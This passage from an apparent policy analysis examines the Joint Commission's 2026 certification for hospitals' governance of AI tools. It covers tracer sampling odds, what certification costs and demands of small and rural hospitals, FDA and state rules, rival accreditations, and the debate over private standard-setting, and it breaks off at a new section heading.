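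The reviewer then asked several people, including users of the tool, how they were using it or why they weren't. Klein summarized the questions as whether staff follow the tool slavishly, whether they know it exists, and whether it helps or hinders them. An emergency nurse answered that she and her colleagues consider the AI's output along with everything else they know about the patient, as they would a white blood cell count.

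That is about the best answer a reviewer could hope for, but it is one nurse's answer, retold by the executive whose department was under review. Klein's whole account comes from the certified party. He mentions no faults, and neither does the Hackensack Meridian Health announcement. The reviewer may have found none, but a network that had corrected several would probably have announced its certificate in the same words.

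Hackensack Meridian Health had most of its governance in place before it applied. It describes a steering committee, a clinical advisory group and a central process for assessing all its AI and automation, and its medical informatics chief told Healthcare Dive that it had been refining the structure for years. The dates also suggest this. If the Joint Commission gave the usual 30 days' notice, the network must have applied by the end of June, and four weeks is too short to build an AI governance system. Those eight weeks are therefore a poor guide to how long certification would take a hospital starting from nothing.

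By early December 2026, no other organization appeared to have announced that it held the certification. Others may have earned it without announcing it, or may still be going through the process. Klein said his network just happened to finish first, which suggests that it knew of other applicants. Still, one known holder after six months is very few for a programme open to every hospital in the country.

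Two similar programmes make it confusing to count the organizations certified by the Joint Commission. In August, the accreditor URAC gave its first healthcare AI accreditations to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026) reported on 2 December that the American College of Radiology had started its own accreditation, with ten pilot sites in 2027. Neither accreditation confers the Joint Commission's certification.

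### What tracers can find

A tracer examines one tool closely, so a review can cover only a few tools. Suppose a hospital has 100 tools in its inventory and governs 10 of them badly, for example by not testing them locally or by making nobody responsible for them. If the reviewer picks three at random, the probability that all three are well governed is 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98, or about 73%. The chance of picking at least one badly governed tool is therefore only 27%.

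In general, for N tools of which K are badly governed, and n picks:

P(at least one badly governed tool) = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a hospital with 100 listed tools, the formula gives:

| Tools picked | 2 badly governed | 10 badly governed | 30 badly governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% | 66% |
| 5 | 10% | 42% | 84% |
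| 10 | 19% | 67% | 98% |
| 25 | 44% | 95% | over 99% |

If a reviewer picks three of a hospital's 100 tools, a hospital that neglects 10 of them will usually pass without any of the 10 being picked. A hospital that neglects 30 still has about a one-in-three chance of a clean result. The chance falls below 5% only if the hospital neglects at least 63. Three clean tracers are therefore good evidence that a hospital is not neglecting most of its tools, but weak evidence of anything better.

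Checking more tools would help, but it would take longer. The equity review allows three hours for at least five patients, or about 36 minutes each. At that pace, checking the 25 tools needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 10 would take 15 hours, or a full day for each of two reviewers.

These figures also depend on the reviewer recognizing bad governance every time. If the reviewer recognizes it only four times in five, the 27% falls to 22%.

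The calculation understates the chance of finding a fault that affects every tool. If a hospital never trains anyone to use its AI tools, a single tracer can reveal the problem. Tracers are good at finding such hospital-wide faults, which are important because the certification is mostly about the hospital's general way of working. The low odds apply to lapses with individual tools, such as a neglected sepsis alert, which can still hurt patients even if the hospital looks after its other 99 tools.

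Reviewers may also pick tools by risk instead of at random, which can change the chance of finding a badly governed one. Suppose 20 of the 100 tools are high risk, and the reviewer takes all three picks from those. If 6 of the 10 badly governed tools are among the 20, the chance of finding at least one rises to 68%. But if the hospital has concentrated on governing its high-risk tools, as it should, perhaps only one of the 20 is badly governed, and the chance drops to 15%. Picking by risk is still the right approach, because a missed fault in a sepsis alert matters more than one in a billing-code tool. A sensible reviewer might add one pick from the lowest-risk tools, where a hospital is least likely to have prepared.

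A reviewer can't pick a tool that is missing from the inventory. If a hospital has 100 tools, 10 of them bad, and lists them all, three random picks have a 27% chance of including a bad one. The chance is zero at a second hospital that has the same tools but hasn't listed the 10 bad ones because it never noticed them. This part of the review is easier for the second hospital, even though it is worse governed.

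A reviewer can get around this by starting on the ward, where nurses and doctors can show which of their programs make predictions or draft text. The reviewer can then look for each one in the inventory. Klein describes reviewers choosing tools only from the inventory, but reviewers in the equity programme already walk through the building and talk to staff, so they could do this check during an on-site AI review. Before applying, a hospital can run the same check by sending someone to a few wards for an afternoon with a copy of the inventory.

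## Whether small and rural providers can meet the requirements

Hackensack Meridian Health, the only organization known to hold the certification, already had a steering committee and a clinical advisory group when it applied. Many small hospitals have neither, but William Walders told Healthcare Dive that "anyone on the spectrum of maturity" can adopt the certification.

When the interviewer asked about small, rural hospitals that depend on Medicaid, Ken Grubbs cited the flexible standards and the field review as reasons to think they could cope. Walders said the Joint Commission wanted to avoid the kind of rule that would require a clinic to have "seven different titles with seven unique expertises" to vet one machine.

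The field review is the weaker reason, because the Joint Commission has not said how many small hospitals replied, and they may well be underrepresented. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that hospitals that did not answer a national technology survey were more likely to be small, rural and independent, and hospitals too busy to answer a survey are probably also too busy to comment on draft standards.

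### Allowances in the 2025 guidance

The seven elements of the 2025 guidance are less demanding for small hospitals than they first appear. Hospitals can use their existing quality, safety and compliance structures "when possible", and can scale monitoring to their setting and each tool's risk. Much of the advice on bias also applies only "when possible".

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI also allow a hospital to monitor its AI tools by paying a third party, using a dashboard from the tool's vendor, or relying on functions built into its electronic record. This allowance is the most valuable one for a hospital with no data analyst, but it is also the riskiest, because a vendor may then supply the evidence on its own product. A small hospital that relies on a vendor's dashboard should at least compare it with a few cases that its own staff have reviewed.

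The guidance calls for hospitals to make sure that tools are "appropriately tuned and/or tested on local data", with no exception for size. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, think a small community hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor, and may be unable to carry out an independent bias audit. They write that the guidance "may be aspirational" for many hospitals. They wrote before the certification existed, so their criticism applies to its standards only where the standards require the same work.

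### Who tests AI tools now

A study by Paige Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, used 2,425 acute-care hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Local testing was more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to health systems or built their own tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

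Newer figures come from the 2024 survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief, found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 71% had tested all or most. The breakdown by type of hospital appears to use the stricter measure:

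| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

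Size matters less than system membership. The gap in accuracy testing between the smallest and largest hospitals is 9 percentage points, while the gap between independent hospitals and members of a system is 35. The electronic record supplier also makes a large difference, with 80% of hospitals that use the market leader testing for accuracy, compared with 52% of the rest. These are raw comparisons, and the categories overlap, since many independent hospitals are also small and rural. Still, they suggest that the main problem for small hospitals is that they have nobody to share the work with.

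The gap also widened between 2023 and 2024, as accuracy testing stayed at 59% among critical access hospitals but rose from 63% to 74% among other hospitals.

The survey probably overstates how much local testing is done at small hospitals that belong to systems. The question was whether anyone had evaluated the models on data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes if its parent system had tested the tool in a distant city. But 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, so some hospitals that appear not to have tested may have done so. Only 51% of hospitals replied, and Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to compensate.

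*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), a later survey, reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 but gives no figures for local testing. After adjusting for other characteristics, critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but the difference for generative AI was not statistically significant. Small hospitals can therefore no longer put off governance by saying they have no AI. They are most likely to have a tool that drafts notes, but the national surveys of local testing covered only predictive models.

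### What testing and governance cost

Published cost estimates are few, and all of them come from large institutions. Glenn Cohen, one of the three legal scholars who called the guidance aspirational, said in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that people at major hospital systems had told him that properly vetting a complex new algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), in *Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”*, cite their team's 2017 estimate of nearly $220,000 to implement one model at one institution. They attribute much of the difficulty to electronic records, which hospitals customize so heavily that each new site has to prepare its data again.

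Staff support adds to the cost. *Paying for clinical AI* describes an academic health system that offered a note-drafting tool to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user, but needed a ten-person team to install it, train people and fix problems, or about one support worker for every 240 clinicians. At that ratio, a hospital with 12 clinicians would need about two hours of support a week. In practice it would need more, because connecting the tool to the electronic health record takes about as much work for 12 users as for 1,200.

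None of these figures is the price of certification. The two larger figures cover complex tools and include implementation, which a hospital pays for whether or not it seeks certification. They would be a poor guide to what a small hospital spends to check a finished product that a larger hospital has already tested.

Palmieri and colleagues support Cohen's broader complaint about waste. They point out that hospitals can rely on state licensing instead of each examining every doctor's competence. AI has no equivalent licensing body, so thousands of hospitals may repeat much the same test.

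### Borrowing from a larger hospital

Some rural hospitals already share the work. In *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026), a discussion the American Hospital Association published with Microsoft's sponsorship, Amy McDaniel of Iowa Specialty Hospital said that her hospital gets its electronic health record through the University of Iowa and benefits from the university's oversight and vetting of vendors. Within her hospital, the cybersecurity team handles most of the AI oversight, and the hospital was "essentially at square one" on policies. Winona Health, a small hospital in Minnesota, oversees AI through its existing IT governance and had only recently written its first AI policy.

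A hospital that shares a host's record system also shares control over the tools in it. Aaron Grigg, a physician at Grande Ronde Hospital in Oregon, said that its host sometimes deploys tools without a process for the hospital's input, while the hospital needs the host's approval for tools it wants. This could cause trouble in a review, because if the reviewer picks the sepsis alert, the small hospital has to explain a tool that somebody else chose, tested and configured. The hospital should therefore get the host's written agreement to give it access to the test results, notify it of changes, and provide a way to turn off the alert locally.

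The host's tests can show that the software works and that the current version has no obvious fault, but not how it performs on the small hospital's patients, who may be older or arrive sicker.

Hospitals without a host have fewer options. CHAI offers its templates free and suggests that small organizations explore sharing services with their peers. The Iowa Hospital Association has a steering group that helps rural hospitals write policies. Richwine and colleagues mention the Health AI Partnership, a network that began at Duke, and say the federal Rural Health Transformation Program may offer a way to build AI capacity. The program's money has also made vendors interested in rural hospitals, giving the hospitals some bargaining power, according to Laura Kreofsky of Microsoft, itself one of those vendors.

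Most of this help is advice, documents or money. Above all, an independent hospital lacks someone to test a tool on patients like its own, and none of these sources describes a service that would do this for any small hospital that asked.

### A 25-bed hospital with three tools

A hypothetical critical access hospital has 25 beds and uses a sepsis alert, a note-drafting tool and a billing-code tool. The alert comes with the electronic health record system, which a larger hospital hosts. Twelve clinicians use the note-drafting tool, 40 nurses may have to answer the alert, and two people work in billing. About 40 patients a year have sepsis. The hospital already has a quality committee, a privacy officer and an incident reporting system.

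The table gives the least arrangement that would plausibly satisfy each area of the standards. All the hours are assumptions.

| Area | Least plausible arrangement | Hours to set up | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | AI policy adapted from a template; half an hour a month on the agenda of the five-person quality committee; a senior nurse as AI lead, four hours a month | 20 | 78 |
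| Data management | Business associate agreement and data-use terms on file for each tool; monthly check of access logs | 16 | 12 |
| Risk and bias reduction | Written risk rating and model card for each tool; the host's results by patient group; annual review | 12 | 6 |
| Monitoring, evaluation and validation | Register of tools; initial check of each tool, then regular samples | 40 | 64 |
| Transparency, education and training | Notice and script for patients; an hour's training for each clinician and biller, half an hour for each nurse | 10 | 34 |
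| Total | | 98 | 194 |

Meeting the requirements would take an estimated 292 hours in the first year, about 14% of one full-time job. At an assumed $75 an hour, that is roughly $22,000, excluding the certification fee and any charges from lawyers or vendors. If the work took twice as long as estimated, it would still take only a little more than a quarter of a full-time job.

The monitoring hours go to simple checks. A nurse reviews every sepsis case, at 15 minutes each, to see whether the alert went off before staff had acted. Forty cases are too few for a precise estimate of sensitivity, so the hospital relies on the host for that and uses its own reviews to catch gross failures. For imaging tools, where experts can't recheck every case, *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends sampling cases where the radiologist overruled the tool or where a missed finding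 caused a safety event. The nurse could likewise review a few alerts that doctors dismissed.

Each month, someone compares ten notes from the note-drafting tool with the recordings. Grigg wants to see how much of each draft clinicians edit, and the hospital could take most of its sample from notes that doctors signed without changes. A human coder checks ten billing records a month.

The AHA also recommends revalidating all AI tools annually, which Schneck Medical Center in Indiana already requires. For this hospital, revalidation could mean an annual meeting where the AI lead presents the year's samples and the host's latest results, and the committee decides whether to keep each tool.

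Nobody outside the Joint Commission can be sure whether this would pass. The small hospital would have something to show for each item the reviewer requested at Hackensack, though most of the evaluation data on its riskiest tool would come from outside the hospital. Joel Klein, Hackensack's digital chief, was encouraging about what governance takes, telling Digital Health Insights that "you need to have a process, whatever it is."

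The arrangement depends heavily on the AI lead, who has another job. CHAI lists staff turnover among the particular problems of community health centres, and a hospital this size should have a second person who knows where the records are and how to turn off the alert.

It also depends on the host. Without one, the hospital would have to find its own evidence that the sepsis alert works, from the vendor or from similar hospitals, and might reasonably decide not to use the alert. It could still apply with the other two tools, but its patients would go without an alert that might have helped them. Cohen warns of this kind of divide between hospitals that can afford to vet AI and those that can't.

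### One certificate for very different hospitals

The flexibility that lets this hospital apply also makes its certificate harder to interpret. Another hospital might have tested its sepsis alert on 20,000 of its own patients and have two analysts monitoring it. Both would hold the same certificate, and a patient could not tell which had done more testing and monitoring. A Mercy executive quoted by CHAI praised the playbooks for letting each organization adapt governance to its "maturity, and risk tolerance", but patients with sepsis have no reason to want their hospital to tolerate more risk because it is small.

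Strict standards would make the certificate clearer but exclude many hospitals. If the Joint Commission required hospitals to test each sepsis alert on 400 local cases, enough for a fairly precise estimate, the 25-bed hospital would need ten years to collect them. Even a requirement to test most of their predictive models for accuracy would have excluded more than half of the independent hospitals using such models in 2024, based on what those hospitals reported.

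The best argument for flexibility is that the certification is voluntary. A hospital that can't meet strict standards can keep using the same tools uncertified, with less reason to write a policy or review its missed cases, so its patients gain nothing from the stricter standards. A small hospital with three tools may also monitor each one more closely than a large hospital with 200.

This argument justifies flexibility about who does the work, but not about what the hospital has to know. It matters to a patient whether anybody has tested the alert on similar patients, whether staff review the cases it misses, and whether someone on duty can turn it off, but not who ran the test or whether AI has its own committee. The Joint Commission could require all three safeguards for high-risk tools, and a 25-bed hospital with a host could meet them. Some independent hospitals could not, and that seems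 the right result for a sepsis alert.

The certificate could also state its scope by showing whether the hospital tests its high-risk AI tools itself or relies on another organization's tests. The Joint Commission already does something like this for stroke. According to Midwest Medical Edition's *Columbus Community Hospital Earns Acute Stroke Ready Hospital Certification*, the Acute Stroke Ready certification recognizes hospitals that provide immediate treatment and stabilization close to home. Other certifications cover more advanced stroke care. Small hospitals might dislike what looks like a lower grade, but boards and patients would know what the certification covered.

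Results from certified hospitals could settle much of the argument, but only one certificate holder is known so far, so there is almost nothing to compare. If small and large hospitals had similar rates of missed sepsis cases and serious errors in notes, after allowing for differences in their patients, the flexible standards would be working. If the small ones did clearly worse, the Joint Commission would need firmer minimums or a separate certificate. It could also publish how many hospitals of each size apply, withdraw and pass.

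## What a voluntary certificate counts for

The certificate gives a hospital no new legal rights and does not release it from any legal duty. It has value only if others, such as patients, vendors, insurers or judges, give it weight, and so far its clearest use is publicity.

### Medicare and other federal duties

A hospital can take part in Medicare with or without the certificate, and an accredited hospital that never applies for it keeps its deemed status.

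A certified hospital must still meet Medicare's Conditions of Participation, which require every hospital to run a quality improvement programme that uses data and covers the whole hospital. An inspector looking into a death after a missed sepsis alert could cite the hospital under that requirement, even if it had passed its AI review a month earlier.

A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act gave hospitals until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination resulting from tools that support care decisions. The bias checks a hospital does for the certification could help it show such efforts, but the rule required them whether or not the hospital was certified.

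The law firm Mintz's *May 2026 Health Policy Update* (2026) described federal policy on AI in healthcare as unsettled after the White House delayed a planned order on AI and cybersecurity.

### What the FDA reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software, by examining the product and what the manufacturer claims for it. The Joint Commission looks at how a hospital uses its AI tools. A certified hospital may therefore use many tools that the FDA has never reviewed.

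Congress took some software out of the FDA's hands in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act excludes certain functions from the legal definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) discusses the four criteria for decision-support software, all of which a product has to meet to escape review:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
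2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a healthcare professional, or makes recommendations to one, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

AI that reads CT scans fails the first criterion, so the FDA reviews it. AI that assigns billing codes is outside the FDA's authority because the same Act separately excludes administrative software. A tool that only records visits and drafts notes is usually outside it too, but a version that also suggested diagnoses could count as a device.

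The sepsis alert is the hard case because of the fourth criterion. A nurse who gets a score built from dozens of measurements, with little time to act on it, can hardly review its basis properly. A particular alert's regulatory status depends on its design and the vendor's claims, so a hospital should ask the vendor to state that status in writing.

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation" and promote innovation in AI, although the revised guidance does not specifically mention AI. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unusual that the agency did not seek public comment first, because they consider the changes more than minor. Cooley's lawyers call the same changes incremental.

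On 18 August, the agency then published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to assess their risk, review them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper sorts risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, the country's largest business lobby, supports using these two criteria but wants the FDA to exclude software that is not legally a device.

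The FDA has asked questions about generative AI devices but has not yet settled its rules. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, providers and manufacturers all replied. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments with competing advice.

Even a strict final FDA policy would not cover much of the AI that hospitals use. Sepsis alerts like Epic's make predictions rather than generate text, so a paper on generative AI doesn't cover them. Note-drafting tools do generate text, but most are not medical devices. For tools like these, the hospital's own checks matter more than anything the FDA is now considering.

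### State laws on disclosure and use

States have gone further than the federal government in telling hospitals what to do. The table lists some of the main state laws as passed. Lawmakers often amend such laws, so hospitals should check the current text.

| State law | In force from | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| California, Assembly Bill 3030 | January 2025 | A message to a patient about clinical matters that generative AI wrote must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it |
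| California, Senate Bill 1120 | January 2025 | A licensed professional, not an AI tool, must make a health plan's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary |
| Texas, Senate Bill 1188 | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI in diagnosis must tell the patient and review the records it creates |
| Texas, House Bill 149 | January 2026 | Providers must disclose the use of AI in care by the day the care begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency |
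| Illinois, House Bill 1806 | August 2025 | AI may not provide therapy; a therapist who uses it to record or transcribe sessions needs the patient's consent |

State laws treat the same tool differently. A sepsis alert goes to a nurse, so California's disclaimer rule doesn't apply to it, but a Texas hospital probably has to tell patients about it. California requires a disclaimer when a messaging system sends a reply by itself, but not when a doctor reads the draft before sending it. Some states, including California, also require everyone's consent to record a private conversation, which affects every note-drafting tool.

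These duties are stricter than the 2025 guidance, which has hospitals notify patients "when appropriate". A Texas hospital with a policy of telling patients about AI only when they ask could fit the guidance and pass its review, but still break state law.

Fierce Healthcare reported in early 2026 that President Trump had issued an executive order aimed at replacing state AI laws with a national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so hospitals should assume that a state law binds them until Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

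### The federal health department and private certifiers

The Biden administration was open to private bodies checking health AI. In a plan published days before the administration left office, its health department expected a "public/private approach to quality assurance". The plan cited an article by CHAI's leaders that proposed a national network of testing laboratories.

The current administration rejected that idea. In the Washington Examiner in October 2025, Makary and Jim O'Neill, then the department's deputy secretary, wrote that it would not let CHAI or any other private group act as an "implicitly government-backed regulator". The administration would not pay for assurance laboratories either. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, praised the article and accused CHAI of building a "regulatory cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight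 and regulation*. O'Neill had already told Politico, "They don't speak for us", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*.

These statements are hostile to CHAI, but they don't forbid private certification. The op-ed does not mention the Joint Commission, and it welcomes groups that offer suggestions for best practice. O'Neill repeated the distinction some weeks later in Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*, saying that private companies may "team up with each other" but that AI firms could talk to the department directly without paying dues to anyone. He also called for "much lighter regulation".

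O'Neill's departure from the department was reported in February 2026, four months before the certification came out. A hospital can safely assume that the department does not endorse the certificate, but has no obvious reason to fear a penalty for holding one.

### Who might reward a certified hospital

The Joint Commission's 2025 *Guidance on the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* summarizes the benefits of following it as safety, better outcomes, data protection, trust and efficiency. The summary does not include legal protection or lower insurance premiums. Other parties would have to provide those rewards, and they have acted on some possible incentives much more than on others.

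Hackensack Meridian Health has already used the certificate to promote its reputation, announcing it as an honour that marks the network out as "a national leader" in responsible AI. That is a generous reading, since the Joint Commission certifies hospitals against a set of requirements and does not rank them.

The network gained this publicity fairly easily. Certification took three weeks, according to Healthcare Dive, although the network had already been using its governance framework for four years. Organizations pay a fee that depends on their type and size. CHAI's Brian Anderson said many member health systems were preparing to follow, but this is still a prediction, and CHAI is the Joint Commission's partner.

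A certificate probably won't influence patients much, since someone with sepsis goes to the nearest emergency department. It may impress boards, prospective staff and business partners more.

URAC's *Health Care AI* promises "Faster Procurement" to developers who earn its accreditation, because buyers will hesitate less. It gives no figures, and URAC sells the accreditation. The Joint Commission certifies hospitals, which are the buyers, so its certificate would have to affect purchasing less directly. A certified hospital could tell a vendor that it needs a model card and audit rights to pass its next review. CommonSpirit, the 150-hospital system that dropped a note-drafting vendor over patient data, enforced such terms without a certificate, but a smaller hospital might find it useful to cite the review.

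There is already one report of pressure on vendors. According to Gizmodo, O'Neill said industry officials had told him that start-ups felt they needed to join CHAI. Anderson replied that they join to get to know their customers. Both accounts could be true, and neither involves a hospital refusing to buy from a non-member.

**Liability insurers.** An insurer could charge certified hospitals less, or ask about AI governance before it renews a policy. Neither the launch coverage nor Hackensack's announcement mentions an insurer doing either. To base a discount on evidence, an insurer would need to know that certified hospitals have fewer or cheaper claims, and one known holder is too few to show this. Questions on a renewal form seem more likely to come first, because they cost the insurer nothing. An applicant can ask its insurer about both before paying for a review.

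Medicare does not pay a certified hospital more. A private health plan could require the certificate in its contracts, and URAC includes payers among the audiences its own AI accreditation should impress. Many health plans already require specialty pharmacies to be accredited before joining their networks, which makes a voluntary credential a practical necessity. A similar requirement for hospitals' use of AI is speculation, and it would be awkward for a plan in a region where no hospital held the certificate.

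Payers already influence AI billing tools through audits. Mintz notes that the federal health department is using AI in audits and enforcement for the health programmes it funds. If a coding tool repeatedly proposes a diagnosis that the record doesn't support, the department may well find the pattern, and a certificate will not excuse the overpayment.

**Courts.** In a negligence case, the jury decides what a reasonably careful hospital would have done. It might look to the 2025 guidance or the certification standards. That is a prediction, but it has a strong precedent in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), in which an 18-year-old with a broken leg lost part of it after poor treatment. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed the jury to consider national accreditation standards, state licensing rules and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of reasonable care, though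 none was conclusive.

Lawyers on both sides could use the AI documents similarly. A patient's lawyer might argue that the guidance shows that local testing of a sepsis alert is a known and feasible precaution. The hospital could answer that the guidance is non-binding and that few others follow it in full. In *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Yoo, Ratican and colleagues advise organizations to consider tracking an "evolving industry consensus". The hospital's argument that few others follow the guidance becomes weaker as more hospitals adopt the same practices.

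A certificate would help the defence somewhat, as evidence that an outsider had looked at the hospital's process. But the case would be about one patient and one alert, and the reviewer may never have examined the tool that produced it. In *Darling*, the plaintiff used the hospital's own bylaws as evidence against it. A plaintiff could use an AI policy the same way if it promised monthly checks that the hospital skipped, so hospitals should promise only the checks they will carry out.

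Hospitals have good reason to care about this, because an injured patient will probably sue the doctor or the health system before the vendor. Anderson went further, telling Gizmodo that the party ultimately liable for a model is "not the vendor, it's the doctor, it's the health system". That overstates the law, because a patient may also sue the manufacturer of a defective product, and a contract can make the vendor cover some of the hospital's losses.

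### Other programmes and the "first of its kind" claim

Hospitals and vendors can choose from several credentials for AI, and they assess different things.

| Programme | Who is assessed | What reviewers check | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission certification, June 2026 | Hospitals and health systems, possibly other providers | Governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, transparency and training | Hackensack Meridian Health |
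| URAC accreditation, September 2025 | Users and developers of health AI, on separate pathways | Users: plans for testing, monitoring, training and disclosure. Developers: training data, testing before release, drift, disclosure to customers | Guidehealth and RediMinds, as users and developers; SandsRx, as a user |
| American College of Radiology accreditation, announced December 2026 | Radiology facilities | Governance, security, technical integration, local acceptance testing, training, continuous monitoring | Nobody yet; ten pilot sites in early 2027 |
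| ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023 | Any organization that develops, supplies or uses AI, in any industry | The management system for AI, including risk and impact assessments, controls and internal audits | Technology companies such as Amazon Web Services and Anthropic |

URAC's accreditation is the closest rival to the Joint Commission's certification. URAC's reviewers ask how a hospital will test a tool in its own setting and make sure that it suits the hospital's patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. URAC removes the applicant's name before its review board decides, so a famous hospital gets no advantage. Its chief executive, Shawn Griffin, said URAC would not expect a community clinic and a large academic centre to have identical arrangements. The Joint Commission has a similar position on size.

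None of the first three organizations to earn URAC's AI accreditation is a hospital. Guidehealth provides population health services, SandsRx is a specialty pharmacy, and RediMinds is an AI firm whose accredited tools help settle payment disputes. Pennic reports that the review prompted RediMinds to write formal rules on employees' use of unapproved AI. Healthcare Innovation's *First Organizations Earn URAC's AI Accreditation* confirms that Guidehealth was accredited in both roles.

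The radiology programme examines a single department in more detail. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), it includes local acceptance testing of imaging AI and will cover some applications that the FDA does not regulate as devices. A hospital could hold this accreditation for its radiology department and the Joint Commission's certificate for the whole organization. The two reviews would overlap on the inventory, training and governance of the same scanners, and the hospital would pay for both.

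ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. Independent audit firms, not the standard's publishers, issue the certificates, which usually last three years with a check every year. A hospital is most likely to see the standard mentioned in a vendor's sales documents. A certificate shows that an auditor has examined how the vendor manages AI, but not that the vendor's note-drafting tool writes accurate notes.

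Joint Commission (2026) announced its certification as "First of Its Kind Exclusively Designed for Healthcare Organizations". Fierce Healthcare's launch report shortened this to "first of its kind", which is wrong without the rest of the phrase because URAC had launched what it called the nation's first health care AI accreditation on 15 September 2025, more than eight months earlier. URAC's accreditation was open to hospitals from the start.

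The full claim is true only because of the word "exclusively", since URAC also accredits developers and ISO/IEC 42001 covers every industry. But URAC's pathway for users is also designed for healthcare organizations, so the distinction matters little to a hospital choosing between URAC and the Joint Commission.

Radiology had a recognition scheme even earlier. American College of Radiology (2024) launched ARCH-AI in June 2024, billed as the first national AI quality assurance programme for radiology facilities. Facilities attest to their own compliance, which is weaker than an outside review. The college plans to retire ARCH-AI once its formal accreditation exists, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*.

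The Joint Commission seems to have issued its first certificate before URAC did. Hackensack announced its certificate on 29 July 2026, a week before the report of URAC's first awards.

### The dispute over private standard-setting

Supporters, including executives at the Joint Commission and URAC, which both sell such reviews, argue that somebody has to set standards while the government does not. William Walders of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that his organization felt an obligation to fill "a bit of a gap." Griffin said URAC had seen no need for an AI accreditation until Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. After that, he asked, "who is looking out for the patients here?"

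Mark Hagland, a trade editor with no programme to sell, also supported the collaboration in Healthcare Innovation's *Why the Joint Commission/CHAI Collaboration Around AI Makes Perfect Sense* (2025). He thought hospitals needed practical help with a technology unlike any they had dealt with before, and that the two organizations were natural partners. But he was writing about the guidance, before anyone could see what certification would involve.

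Opponents mostly fear that established companies will write rules that shut out their competitors. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican member of Congress, said in 2024 that CHAI and the proposed testing laboratories did not "pass the smell test". Julie Yoo of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, argued that extra layers of review were "slowing down real innovation". Her firm invests in health start-ups, so it too has money at stake. Both were criticizing product reviews, which are not part of the certification.

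The cost objection applies more directly. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. He did not name the hospital, and the figure covers governance, not certification. Still, if private standards lead hospitals to copy that kind of oversight, patients and insurers will pay for it.

Griffin also argues that an accreditor can change its rules faster than a regulator can. Critics could respond that a private body can also change its rules without the public hearings and appeals that bind a government agency. In this case, though, the Joint Commission asked organizations to comment on its draft, while the FDA revised its January guidance without asking for comments. But the FDA's guidance is free to read, and the Joint Commission has not published the wording of its standards.

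On balance, supporters have the better case as long as certification stays voluntary. The gap is real for sepsis alerts and note-drafting tools, and a hospital that dislikes the standards can ignore them. The complaint about unaccountable rules would be much stronger if certification became mandatory and hospitals could no longer refuse it.

### Could the requirements become part of accreditation?

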